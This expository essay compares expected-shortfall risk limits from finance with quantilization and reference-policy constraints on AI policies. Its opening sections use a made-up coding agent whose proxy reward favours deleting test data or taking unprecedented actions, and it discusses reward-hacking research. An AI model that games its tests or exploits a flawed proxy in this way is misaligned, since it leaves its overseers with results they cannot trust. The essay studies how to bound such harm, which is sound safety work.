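# Expected-shortfall limits and quantilization as bounds on an AI policy's tail risk

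## The problem and its terms: proxy rewards, reference policies and expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, a risk measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Quantilization, a proposal from AI safety, has a system sample from the better-scoring part of a trusted source's behaviour instead of taking whichever action scores highest. Both address harm that is rare and very large. For a bank this is a loss on a portfolio, and for an AI system it is an action that the system takes because its training objective was imperfect, and that the people or earlier models it learned from would almost never have taken. Comparing the two methods requires a common vocabulary, most of it simple probability.

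### Proxy rewards and rare harms

Much AI training works by reinforcement. The system tries an action, a scoring rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Designers can seldom write down what they want, so they use a *proxy reward*, a score that mostly goes up when things go well. A company that wants an assistant to solve its customers' problems may train it on star ratings, which also go up when the assistant flatters people or promises refunds it cannot give. An action's *true cost* is the harm it does, whether or not anyone can measure it. A safety rule has to work with *measured cost*, an estimate of true cost from a classifier, an audit or a panel of raters, and this estimate can be wrong just as the proxy can.

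A bad proxy may look fine until a system is optimised for it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a "base policy", an existing way of behaving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that this policy meets. The correlation can break down when optimisation moves the system towards other situations and actions. They find this pattern in several realistic settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's ratings of their outputs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition: a correlated proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which here is the base policy. By this definition, a system that falls well short of the ideal but still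 earns more true reward than the reference policy is not reward hacking.

The harmful actions to worry about are mostly rare. If the base policy often took a harmful action, the harm would show up in the data and weaken the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and someone would fix the proxy. An action that the base policy takes once in a million tries will probably not appear in the data, however much damage it does.

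Testing has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests. A trial of 1,000 requests will miss the problem about 99 times out of 100, while a million requests after release will produce about ten such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this gap by estimating the probability that each query draws out the bad behaviour. It finds that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and its forecasts hold across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that common evaluations draw only one or a few answers to each query, so their results are noisy and a rare answer can go undiscovered until the model is in use.

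In a simple example, a coding agent is asked to get a failing program to pass its tests. Its four possible actions are to fix the fault (ordinary), patch over it (careless), delete the data that makes the tests fail (ruinous), or do something no engineer has ever done (novel). The numbers in this example are made up.

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
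| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Careless | 9% | 2 | 10 |
| Ruinous | 1% | 3 | 1,000 |
| Novel | 0% | 10 | 100,000 |

The *reference policy*, γ, is the trusted policy against which deviation is measured, which here is what human engineers do. Its mean true cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.8, and the ruinous action accounts for 10 of that. An agent that maximises the proxy takes the novel action every time, at a true cost of 100,000, about 8,500 times the reference's mean. If the novel action is removed, the agent takes the ruinous one instead, at about 85 times the mean. Yet the proxy is not absurd. It differs by only a point or two over the actions people normally take, and watching the 90% of cases in which the engineer does the ordinary thing would reveal little about its faults.

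### Staying near a reference policy

A list of forbidden actions would miss the novel action, which by construction nobody has thought of. A reference policy can limit harm without such a list. People have lived with its consequences, so the actions it often takes cannot be too harmful on average, even if no one can say how harmful each action is. This argument is only as good as the reference. The engineers in the example ruin things once in a hundred tries, and a policy that copies them exactly will do the same.

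The basic measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference is the *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable an action is under the new policy than under the reference. The reference takes the ruinous action 1% of the time, so a policy that always takes it has a density ratio of 100 for that action. The reference never takes the novel action, so giving it any positive probability makes the ratio infinite. A *ratio cap* limits the density ratio for every action. With a cap of 10, the agent can take the ruinous action at most 10% of the time and can never take the novel action.

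Language-model training more commonly penalises the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the new policy's own probabilities as the weights:

KL(π ‖ γ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / γ(a) ),

where π is the new policy and the sum runs over actions a. The KL divergence is zero when the policies agree and infinite when π takes an action that γ never takes, so a finite limit rules out the novel action here. Among the actions the reference does take, it is a poor guide to harm. Raise the ruinous action from 1% to 10% and shrink the other two in proportion. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is then only 0.14, but the mean true cost has gone from 11.8 to about 102. A policy that takes the ordinary action every time, at a cost of 1, has a KL divergence of 0.11, nearly as much. A policy that is always careless costs 10, a little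 less than the reference's mean, and its KL divergence is 2.4. None of this is a defect in the mathematics. The KL divergence depends on the probabilities alone, and a tenfold rise in something rare moves an average of logarithms very little.

Other distances put more weight on large ratios. The chi-squared distance is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over the reference's actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses it to prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on its reference in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference. The bound is r times the policy's mean proxy reward, minus a penalty that grows with the chi-squared distance and shrinks as r approaches 1. Training on this bound instead of the raw proxy is cautious, because raising the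 bound raises the improvement that the theorem guarantees.

However, the guarantee depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and the coding agent's proxy would not qualify. If the true reward is the negative of the true cost, that correlation is about −0.57 under the reference policy. Perhaps no sensible designer would knowingly use such a bad proxy, but a designer could miss the problem, because most of the correlation comes from the ruinous 1% and a sample of 50 decisions has a 60% chance of containing no ruinous action. This is a reason to want limits that hold even when the proxy is bad.

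### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Distances between policies don't measure losses. Finance works with the distribution of losses, which has to be summarized as a single number before it can be limited. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, considers the obvious ways to do this and finds problems with most of them. Limiting the average makes sense when ups and downs can safely cancel out over the long run. But for the safety of a building or the avoidance of bankruptcy, Rockafellar asks, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" Limiting the worst possible outcome is safe but may rule out every option. No structure withstands every conceivable earthquake, and in the example not even the reference policy could meet a worst-case limit below 1,000. Limiting the probability of exceeding a threshold is a popular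 compromise, but it doesn't account for how severe a violation is.

That probability limit is another form of what banks call *value at risk*. At *tail fraction* β, the share of worst cases one cares about, the value at risk of a cost c is the smallest amount t such that c is at most t with probability at least 1 − β. For the reference policy at β = 5%, value at risk is 10, because the cost is at most 10 in 99% of cases and at most 1 in only 90%. Value at risk would still be 10 if the ruinous action were a thousand times worse and cost a million.

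*Expected shortfall* (ES), also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast it with value at risk, which is the minimum loss in a portfolio's worst cases. They find it strange that risk managers mostly asked for the minimum loss.

For the reference policy, the worst 10% of cases are the ruinous 1% and the careless 9%, so

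ES at 10% = (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.10 = 109.

The worst 1% of cases are all ruinous, so ES at 1% is 1,000. The worst 5% include all of the ruinous cases but only four of the nine percentage points of careless ones, so ES at 5% is (10 + 0.4) / 0.05 = 208. When several cases share the threshold cost, as the careless ones do here, ES counts only enough of them to fill the tail. Averaging every cost at or above the value at risk would include all the careless cases, 10% of the total, and give 109. Averaging only the costs strictly above it would give 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the correct definition for distributions where a single cost can have positive probability, as happens with any finite list of actions.

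The careful definition matters when risks are added together. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give an example with two risky bonds that never default together. Say each loses 100 with probability 4%. At a tail fraction of 5%, each bond alone has a value at risk of zero, but a portfolio of both loses 100 with probability 8% and so has a value at risk of 100. A bank that set limits desk by desk could approve both bonds and end up with a risk that neither desk had reported. The same could happen to a firm that ran two AI agents, each harmful in a different 4% of cases. Expected shortfall is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the expected shortfall of a combined position never exceeds the sum for its parts, whatever the distribution, provided one uses the definition that splits lumps. This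 property and a few other natural ones (adding a sure loss of 5 raises the risk by 5, doubling a position doubles its risk, and a position that never does worse than another is never riskier) make expected shortfall a *coherent* risk measure.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has moved from value at risk at the 99% level to expected shortfall at 97.5% for market risk (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020, *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*). European insurance rules still use value at risk, at 99.5%, while Swiss insurance rules use expected shortfall at 99%. Each level is one minus the tail fraction, so 97.5% means a tail fraction of 2.5%.

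To estimate expected shortfall from data, one sorts the sample and averages its worst fraction β. Acerbi and Tasche show that this average converges to the true value as the sample grows. Convergence can be slow. A sample of 50 decisions by the reference policy will most likely contain no ruinous action, and then the estimate of ES at 10%, which averages the worst five, is at most 10, while the true value is 109. Expected shortfall has the advantage over value at risk that it depends on the size of rare disasters, but a sample must include some of those disasters to estimate it well.

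One way to set the limit is to allow the new policy no more expected shortfall than the reference policy has. Burzoni and colleagues study limits of this kind, using a benchmark loss instead of a reference policy, and explain why a single tail fraction may not be enough. For example, a normally distributed loss with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125 and another with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 both have an expected shortfall of about 1.33 at a tail fraction of 1%, but the second is more spread out and can go much higher. Expected shortfall at 1% doesn't capture this difference because it only averages the losses in the tail. Burzoni and colleagues therefore set limits at several tail fractions together. For the coding agent, expected shortfall could be limited to at most 109 at a tail fraction of 10% and at most 1,000 at 1%.

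### Two formulas for expected shortfall

The definition as a tail average is easy to understand and awkward to optimise, because which cases belong to the tail changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extended it to all distributions with a finite mean. Write (c − t)⁺ for the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold t, or zero if it does not. Then

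ES_β(c) = min over t of { t + E[(c − t)⁺] / β }.

Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(c > t)/β, since only costs above t have an excess to lose. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction β of cases have costs above t, and rises once fewer than β do, so it is lowest at the value at risk. There, the cost of each case in the worst fraction β is t plus its excess over t, and the formula averages these costs.

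For the reference policy at β = 10%, the expression in braces is 118 at t = 0, 109 at both t = 1 and t = 10, and 190 at t = 100. It is flat between t = 1 and t = 10 because exactly 10% of cases lie above any threshold in that range.

The formula is useful because one can minimise over the threshold and the decision together, without working out which cases are in the tail. With a finite sample and losses that are linear in the decision, as a portfolio's are, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly even when it is large. The formula also simplifies a limit on expected shortfall, because ES_β(c) is at most L exactly when some threshold t makes the expression in braces at most L. The optimiser can therefore treat t as one more variable to choose.

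The other formula, the *dual form*, gives the same number as a worst case over probabilities. ES_β(c) is the highest mean cost one can reach by reweighting the possible outcomes, provided no outcome ends up with more than 1/β times its original probability. At β = 10%, for instance, one can multiply any of the reference's probabilities by up to ten. The most damaging choice puts 10% on the ruinous action and 90% on the careless one, for a mean cost of 100 + 9 = 109. At β = 1%, one can put everything on the ruinous action, for a mean of 1,000. This restriction on the weights is the same kind of ratio cap that limits a policy's distance from its reference.

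For a finite list of outcomes the proof takes a few lines. Let the outcomes have probabilities pᵢ and costs cᵢ, and let wᵢ be new weights that sum to 1, with 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ pᵢ/β. For any threshold t,

Σ wᵢcᵢ = t + Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − t) ≤ t + Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − t)⁺ ≤ t + (1/β) Σ pᵢ(cᵢ − t)⁺.

The first inequality comes from replacing negative terms with zero, and the second from the cap on the weights. The right-hand side is the expression from the minimisation formula. The inequality holds for every t, including the t that minimises the right-hand side, so no permitted reweighting has a mean above ES_β(c).

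We still need a reweighting that attains the bound. We give the outcome with the highest cost its full allowance, pᵢ/β, then do the same for the next highest, and continue until the weights add up to 1. The last outcome to receive any weight gets whatever is left. If t is the cost of that last outcome, every outcome with a higher cost has weight pᵢ/β and every outcome with a lower cost has weight zero. Both inequalities then become equalities, which completes the proof.

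Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, use much the same comparison for finite lists, then take limits to extend the result to every random variable with a finite mean. They trace the first complete derivation, for bounded variables, to a textbook by Föllmer and Schied. The dual representation also gives a quick proof that the expected shortfall of a sum is at most the sum of the expected shortfalls, because applying one reweighting to every part can't produce a larger total loss than choosing the worst reweighting for each part separately.

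### The other "expected shortfall"

The term "expected shortfall" has two meanings. In the literature on risk measures, it means the tail average, but Acerbi and Tasche warned in 2002 that some authors were already using it for something else. In work on hedging, where an investor tries to keep a portfolio above a benchmark, it often means the average amount by which the portfolio falls below that benchmark, sometimes after a loss function has given large gaps extra weight. Bouchard (2010), in *Portfolio management under risk contraints*, treats "minimizing the expected shortfall" as a case of hedging under a limit on expected loss. Calling this quantity *expected loss against a benchmark* is clearer and leaves "expected shortfall" free for the tail average.

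Expected loss against a benchmark can be much smaller than expected shortfall. Suppose the coding agent's benchmark is a loss of 10. The reference policy exceeds it only when it does something ruinous, which happens 1% of the time and produces a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss against the benchmark is therefore 0.01 × 990 = 9.9, while its expected shortfall at 1% is 1,000. The first figure averages over all cases, counting zero for the 99% in which nothing goes wrong, whereas the second averages over only the worst 1%.

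The minimisation formula connects them. Suppose the expected excess of a loss X over some threshold t is at most α, that is, E[(X − t)⁺] ≤ α. Put that t into the formula. Expected shortfall is the minimum over all thresholds, so it cannot be more than the value at this one:

ES_β(X) ≤ t + α/β.

With t = 10 and α = 9.9, the bound is 109 at β = 10% and 1,000 at β = 1%. Both values are exact because 10 is a minimising threshold at both levels. At other levels the bound can be loose. At β = 0.1% it is 9,910, although the reference policy never takes an action with a loss above 1,000. Because the bound involves dividing by β, a limit on expected loss constrains the tail average less tightly as the tail gets thinner.

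The converse is weaker. A limit L on expected shortfall guarantees that the expected excess over some threshold t is at most β(L − t), but t may not be the intended benchmark.

A measure called utility-based shortfall risk reverses the expected-loss limit by fixing the allowance and solving for the threshold t. It is the smallest t for which the expected loss beyond t, weighted by a loss function, stays within that allowance. If the loss function is the excess itself and the allowance is 9, the reference policy's shortfall risk is 100, since 1% of (1,000 − 100) is 9. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk*, prefer this measure to expected shortfall, partly because the loss function can take account of every value a loss might take, while expected shortfall uses only those beyond the value at risk. Another reason is that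 expected shortfall is not "invariant under randomization", which matters a good deal for AI policies.

Two policies can each meet an expected-shortfall limit while a random mixture of them fails it. Suppose the coding agent's limit is 109 at a tail fraction of 10%. Policy A takes the ordinary action 98.92% of the time and the ruinous one 1.08%, for an expected shortfall of 108.9. Policy B takes the careless action 99% of the time and the ruinous one 1%, for an expected shortfall of exactly 109. Both pass. If the agent tosses a coin before each decision to choose which policy to follow, the mixture is ruinous 1.04% of the time and careless 49.5%, and it fails with an expected shortfall of 113. This can't happen under an expected-loss limit with a fixed benchmark, because the mixture's expected loss is the average of the two policies' expected losses. Splitting money between two portfolios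 also avoids the problem, because it averages their losses within each state of the world, which never raises expected shortfall above the weighted average of the two portfolios' values. Rockafellar and Uryasev's convexity results assume that the probabilities do not depend on the decision, but choosing an AI policy means choosing the probabilities themselves.

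## Finding the cheapest portfolio that keeps up with its benchmarks

French law requires companies that run nuclear power plants to hold dedicated funds for dismantling the plants and managing their waste. The bills will come due over decades, and nobody knows how large they will be. A fund that could pay every conceivable bill would tie up a great deal of money, so an operator might accept a smaller one that may fall short, as long as the average shortfall is limited. The mathematical problem is to find the cheapest portfolio whose expected loss against each benchmark, here each bill, stays within a set tolerance.

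A trained AI system faces a similar problem when its designers limit average harm and let it maximise its proxy reward within that limit. In the financial version, we can calculate exactly where an optimiser will put the losses it is allowed. Real funds pay out on many dates, so the limit can apply to each date separately, to each date given the latest news, or to the worst date. A single date is enough to show the main pattern.

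### State prices

Let S be the amount due on the date in question and M the value of the portfolio on that date. Both may depend on the state of the world. The real-world probabilities P give the chance of each state. Market prices imply a second set, the pricing probabilities Q. Ignoring interest, the pricing probability of a state is today's price, in euros, of a contract that pays €1 in that state and nothing otherwise. These prices add up to €1, because holding all the contracts guarantees €1. Today's price of the portfolio is the mean of M under Q.

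This assumes a *complete market*, in which anyone can buy any payoff that depends on the modelled risks at a known price. The operator can therefore choose M state by state. (In an incomplete market some of the contracts don't exist, and a payoff may have no single price.)

The *state price* Z is a state's pricing probability under Q divided by its real-world probability under P, or dQ/dP when there is a continuum of states. It is a density ratio, with Q in place of the new policy and P in place of the reference. If E is the mean under P, then E[Z] = 1 and the portfolio's price is E[ZM].

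Suppose the operator owes €100 million whatever happens, and the world has three possible states. The numbers are made up. The last two columns show what happens if the operator accepts an average shortfall of €50,000 and puts all of it in one state.

| State | P | Q | State price Z | Shortfall in that state | Saving today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | €56,000 | €44,000 |
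| Downturn | 9.9% | 18% | 1.82 | €505,000 | €91,000 |
| Crisis | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | €50 million | €1 million |

Cover that pays €1 in the crisis state costs 2 cents, although its expected payout is a tenth of a cent. Mark-ups like this are normal, though not always this large, because many people want money in a crisis and few can promise to supply it.

### Solving the problem for one date

The limit uses a loss function l, applied to the surplus M − S. It is decreasing and convex, so a shortfall counts for more than a surplus and each extra euro of shortfall counts for at least as much as the one before. The operator wants to

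minimise E[ZM] subject to E[l(M − S)] ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. Write X for the surplus M − S. The price is then E[ZS] + E[ZX]. The first term is the price of matching the benchmark exactly, which the operator can't change, so the task is to make E[ZX] as low as possible while keeping E[l(X)] within α.

Take a state with real-world probability p and pricing probability q, and lower the surplus there by a small amount. Each euro saves q today and uses up p times −l′(X) of the tolerance, where l′ is the slope of l. The saving per unit of tolerance is Z / (−l′(X)). If this ratio were higher in one state than in another, the operator could move some shortfall to the state with the higher ratio and save money without changing the expected loss. At the optimum the ratio must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that

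l′(X) = λZ

for some negative constant λ. Now assume that l is strictly convex and that its slope takes every negative value, getting steeper without limit as the shortfall grows. The slope then has an inverse function I, where I(y) is the surplus at which the slope of l equals y. Solving for X gives

M = S + I(λZ),

with λ chosen so that E[l(I(λZ))] = α.

To check that no other portfolio is cheaper, let X* = I(λZ) and let X be any other surplus that respects the limit. A convex function lies above its tangents, so in every state

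l(X) ≥ l(X*) + λZ(X − X*).

The mean of the left side is at most α, and the mean of the first term on the right is exactly α, so λ(E[ZX] − E[ZX*]) ≤ 0. Since λ is negative, E[ZX] is at least E[ZX*].

The slope of a convex function rises with the surplus, so I is an increasing function. Because λ is negative, a higher state price means a lower surplus. The optimal portfolio therefore falls furthest short in the states that are most expensive to insure, where accepting a given amount of expected loss saves the most money. The size of the bill, S, doesn't affect this pattern because it dropped out of the calculation. A state may be expensive to insure because it is a disaster for everyone, in which case the fund falls short at the worst time.

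Exponential loss gives a formula one can read directly. If l(x) = e^(−kx) − 1, with k positive, the shortfall in each state is log((1 + α)Z)/k, and the total saving compared with matching the benchmark is

( log(1 + α) + KL(Q ‖ P) ) / k.

The second term in the brackets is the KL divergence of the pricing probabilities from the real-world ones, so the operator saves more when the two are further apart. The operator saves even at α = 0, because this loss function is negative for a surplus, so good states can offset bad ones. With k = 1, amounts in millions of euros and α = 0.05, the fund in the table would save about €122,000. It would hold a surplus of €69,000 in the calm state and fall short by €650,000 in the downturn and €3 million in the crisis.

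### When market prices match real-world chances

If Q equals P, every state price is 1 and no state is dearer to insure than any other. A strictly convex loss function then spreads the shortfall evenly. With linear loss, where l is the size of the shortfall and zero for a surplus, the lowest price is

E[S] − α.

The average of S − M can't exceed the average shortfall, which is at most α, so the mean of M is at least E[S] − α. The portfolio M = S − α attains this minimum, as do many others. A shortfall of α in every state has the same average as a shortfall of 1,000α in a state with a probability of 0.1%, so a limit on linear expected loss gives the operator no reason to prefer one to the other.

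With a tail fraction of 5%, expected shortfall is the average shortfall over the worst 5% of outcomes. It is α for the even portfolio and 20α for the concentrated one, so capping it at α rules out the concentrated portfolio. The lowest price is still E[S] − α, because the tail average is never below the mean and the even portfolio meets both limits. With neutral prices, therefore, protection against rare large losses doesn't raise the price. This no longer holds when state prices differ, and traders can exploit limits on expected shortfall too.

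The neutral case also shows what a second benchmark does to the price. Suppose the fund must keep up with two forecasts of the bill, S₁ and S₂, with tolerances α₁ and α₂ and linear loss. The lowest price is the largest of three numbers:

E[S₁] − α₁, E[S₂] − α₂ and E[max(S₁, S₂)] − α₁ − α₂.

The first two numbers come from each limit alone. The third follows because the two shortfalls add up to at least max(S₁, S₂) − M in every state. Suppose two states are equally likely, with S₁ equal to 120 in the first and 80 in the second, and S₂ equal to 80 in the first and 120 in the second. With tolerances of 5, each forecast alone needs a fund of 95, but both together need 110 because one of the forecasts is high in each state. If one benchmark were never below the other, the third number could not be the largest, and the price would be that of the more demanding limit alone.

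### Linear loss with unequal state prices

When loss is linear and state prices differ, the operator strongly prefers to put the entire shortfall in the state with the highest price. Let Y be the shortfall and Z the state price. The saving is at most E[ZY], which is at most the highest state price times E[Y]. Since E[Y] is at most α, the saving is at most α times the highest state price. The operator reaches this bound by putting the entire shortfall in that state.

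In the table this is the crisis, with P = 0.001 and Q = 0.02, so the operator saves 20α today and is 1,000α short if the crisis happens. With a tolerance of €50,000, the operator saves €1 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being €50 million short, which is half the bill. A fund that is always €50,000 short has the same average shortfall but saves only €50,000. An AI system under a limit on average harm would have the same incentive if some rare kind of harm brought it much more proxy reward per unit than other kinds did.

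With three states there is always a highest state price, but many standard models have none. In the Black–Scholes option-pricing model, a stock's logarithmic returns follow a normal distribution, and if the stock is expected to earn more than the risk-free rate, the state price rises without limit as the stock falls. If A is the event that the state price exceeds some number K, a fund that falls short by α/P(A) in that event, and nowhere else, has an expected loss of exactly α. It saves α × Q(A)/P(A), which is more than Kα. Since K can be any number, the saving has no upper bound and the problem has no finite minimum. On paper, the operator could be paid to take on the obligation and still respect the limit.

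The savings grow far more slowly than the possible loss. Suppose the expected excess return over one year is 0.4 times the volatility, a plausible figure for shares. By giving up the worst 1 case in 740, the operator saves about 3.5α and loses 740α if that case occurs. To save 7.4α, it must give up the worst 1 case in 3.5 million and lose 3.5 million times α if that case occurs. If the tolerance α is €50,000, the operator saves about €370,000 in exchange for a 1 in 3.5 million chance of losing €174 billion. The limit allows this, although no one would lend to the operator on those terms.

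Bouchard's borrowing limit doesn't rule out the sequence of funds above either. It requires every trading strategy to keep wealth above some floor, but the floor can differ from one strategy to the next. Each fund in the sequence has a floor, so it meets the limit, even though the floors get lower and lower. Ruling out the sequence requires either a single floor for all strategies or a different loss function.

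Strict convexity works if the slope of the loss function also grows without limit. For example, if the loss is half the square of the shortfall, the optimal shortfall is proportional to the state price. With the tolerance set so that the average shortfall is again €50,000, the fund falls short by about €44,000 in the calm state, €91,000 in the downturn and €1 million in the crisis. The crisis shortfall is a fiftieth of what it was under linear loss, and the saving drops from €1 million to about €72,000. In general, the saving under this quadratic loss is the average shortfall times E[Z²]. In the Black–Scholes market above, E[Z²] is only 1.17, so the problem has a finite answer even though the state price has no maximum.

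The slope of the loss function should keep rising without levelling off, so that the second €50 million of loss in a state counts for more than the first, and the third for more again. Strict convexity alone is not enough, because the slope of a strictly convex function can level off, and the function then behaves like the linear one for large losses. How much more each further loss should count is a judgement about disasters that can't be derived from the market or the mathematics.

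### Quantile hedging and efficient hedging

These ideas grew out of the problem of an investor who has promised a payment but doesn't have enough money to cover it in every state. Covering it in every state, called *super-hedging*, removes the risk, but Bouchard objects that it may require huge and rapidly changing positions and may cost too much. In one model with random volatility, super-hedging an option to buy a share costs as much as the share itself.

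Hans Föllmer and Peter Leukert proposed *quantile hedging* in 1999. The investor has a fixed budget and chooses the portfolio that is most likely to cover the promised payment S in full. Partial coverage counts as failure, so the investor should cover the full payment in some states and none of it in the rest. Covering a state costs its pricing probability times S and raises the chance of success by its real-world probability. The investor should therefore cover states in increasing order of Z × S, the cost per unit of success probability, until the budget runs out.

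Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A statistical test is a rule for which observations lead to rejecting a hypothesis. The lemma identifies the test that detects a false hypothesis most often for a given rate of false alarms. That test ranks observations by a ratio of two probabilities. In quantile hedging, covering a state corresponds to rejecting the hypothesis, and the budget to the false-alarm rate.

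With a budget of €98 million, the operator in the table would cover the calm state and the downturn, giving a 99.9% chance of success, but would have nothing in the crisis. Like value at risk, this criterion ignores the size of a failure. It can even favour leaving the largest payments uncovered, because the ranking uses Z × S. A large payment is expensive to cover, yet covering it raises the chance of success no more than covering an equally likely small one. For example, a bank that has sold a call option must pay the amount by which a share ends above a set price. If the share has an expected excess return of 5% a year and a volatility of 30%, Z × S rises with the share price, so the bank covers the moderate payouts and leaves the largest ones uncovered.

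In 2000 Föllmer and Leukert replaced the probability of a shortfall with its expected loss and called the result *efficient hedging*. Kim and Sin (2013), in *Efficient hedging in general Black-Scholes model*, restate their solutions and extend them to markets where expected returns and volatility change over time. The solution has the same form as M = S + I(λZ), with one important difference: wealth can never be negative, so the shortfall can't exceed the payment S. If the loss is the shortfall raised to a power r above 1, the optimal shortfall is

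the smaller of S and c × Z^(1/(r−1)),

where the constant c depends on the budget. The power controls how far losses pile up in dear states. As long as the cap at S doesn't apply, the crisis shortfall in the table would be about 500 times the calm one at r = 1.5, 22.5 times at r = 2, and fewer than five times at r = 3. As r increases further, the shortfall becomes nearly equal across states.

As r falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the solution approaches an all-or-nothing rule. With linear loss, the investor pays in full in states whose price is below a cut-off and pays nothing in states whose price is above it. States in which the share rises a lot are cheap, so the bank that sold the call option would cover the largest payouts and leave the smaller ones uncovered, which is the reverse of what the quantile hedger does.

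The floor at zero makes the linear problem finite, since a portfolio that is never negative can't have a negative price. Bouchard includes a floor for starting capital in both criteria "in order to avoid degenerate results". If the operator's tolerance rises to €200,000 and there is no floor, the crisis shortfall is €200 million, which leaves the fund €100 million in debt, and the saving is €4 million. A floor at zero limits the crisis shortfall to €100 million, which still empties the fund but uses half the tolerance. The other half allows a shortfall of about €1 million in the downturn, and the saving falls to €2.2 million.

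### Staying close to a whole distribution

An expected-loss limit constrains only a single average, so very different portfolios can meet it. Since 2020, some papers have instead limited how far the distribution of a portfolio's final value can be from that of a benchmark portfolio the investor already trusts. The investors in these papers have a fixed budget and look for the best payoff within that limit, whereas the operator above looked for the lowest price at a given risk.

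Pesenti and Jaimungal (2020), in *Portfolio Optimisation within a Wasserstein Ball*, use the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, sort the outcomes of each portfolio from worst to best, and compare them rank by rank: the worst 1% with the worst 1%, the median with the median. The distance is the square root of the average squared gap,

d(F, G) = ( ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du )^(1/2),

where F⁻¹(u) is the outcome at rank u. It measures how far outcomes have moved in money, and the KL divergence measures how far probabilities have moved. If a benchmark always pays 100 and a portfolio always pays 99, the KL divergence is infinite but the Wasserstein distance is only 1. Conversely, making an enormous loss more likely may barely raise the KL divergence, as with the coding agent's ruinous action, while the squared gap makes it count heavily here. The fund that puts a €50 million shortfall in the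 crisis state is at a distance of €1.6 million from the benchmark, and the fund chosen under squared loss, with the same average shortfall, is at a distance of only €60,000.

But the distance between two distributions doesn't depend on which states the payoffs occur in. Of the two forecasts from earlier, one pays 120 and 80 in two equally likely states and the other pays 80 and 120. Their distributions are identical, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, yet a portfolio that paid the first would fall 40 short of the second in one of the two states. Pesenti and Jaimungal therefore also require the portfolio to be *comonotonic* with the benchmark, meaning the two never move in opposite directions. The Wasserstein distance, which compares payoffs of the same rank, then also compares payoffs in the same state.

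Pesenti and Jaimungal's investor minimises a risk measure, such as expected shortfall, within these limits and at no greater cost than the benchmark. They prove that there is exactly one best strategy. In their numerical examples, the investor who minimises expected shortfall gets a higher mean and a smaller variance than the benchmark, but a lower median. Much of the probability in the benchmark's bad tail moves to a single point near the edge of the tail, because improving outcomes beyond that point would not reduce the tail average. An investor who cares about the upper tail gets a higher mean and a larger variance. The changes grow with the permitted distance from the benchmark. Earlier work without the distance limit or the comonotonicity requirement found optimal portfolios with only two or three possible outcomes, which they consider unsatisfactory in practice.

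### Charging more for losses than for gains

The Wasserstein distance treats outcomes 10 above and 10 below the benchmark as equally far from it. Pesenti, Vanduffel and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal payoff under Bregman-Wasserstein divergence constraints*, argue that investors don't see the two as equivalent. People generally feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, and a pension fund or insurer that falls short may be unable to pay what it owes, while a surplus does no such harm.

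They replace the squared gap with a *Bregman divergence*. Choose a convex function φ and draw its tangent at the benchmark outcome b. The charge for an outcome z is the height of φ above that tangent at z:

B(z, b) = φ(z) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(z − b).

The Bregman–Wasserstein divergence is the average of this charge over all ranks. With φ(x) = x², it is the squared Wasserstein distance. With φ(x) = x ln x, which curves more sharply at low values, a benchmark of 1 gives a charge of 0.153 for falling short by 0.5 and 0.108 for a gain of 0.5. The charge is also larger for deviations from a low benchmark, and this can outweigh the difference between losses and gains. For example, an outcome of 1.5 against a benchmark of 0.8 has a charge of 0.243, while an outcome of 0.8 against a benchmark of 1.5 has a charge of 0.197.

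The investor now maximises expected utility, where utility u rises with wealth but ever more slowly. At each rank, the optimal outcome y solves

u′(y) = kZ + m(φ′(y) − φ′(b)),

where k and m are non-negative constants that depend on the budget and on the divergence limit, and Z is the state price. If the divergence limit has no effect, m is zero and marginal utility is proportional to the state price. This is the same rule as l′(X) = λZ in the hedging problem, with utility in place of loss. If the limit does bind, the extra term pulls y towards b.

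The cheapest way to obtain any given distribution of payoffs is to put the lowest payoffs in the states with the highest prices, a result that Pesenti and colleagues trace to Philip Dybvig in 1988. Suppose two equally likely states have prices of 0.5 and 1.5 per unit of probability. A payoff of 120 in the first and 80 in the second costs 90, while the reverse costs 110. A limit that depends only on the distribution can restrict how bad the low payoffs are, but not which states they fall in.

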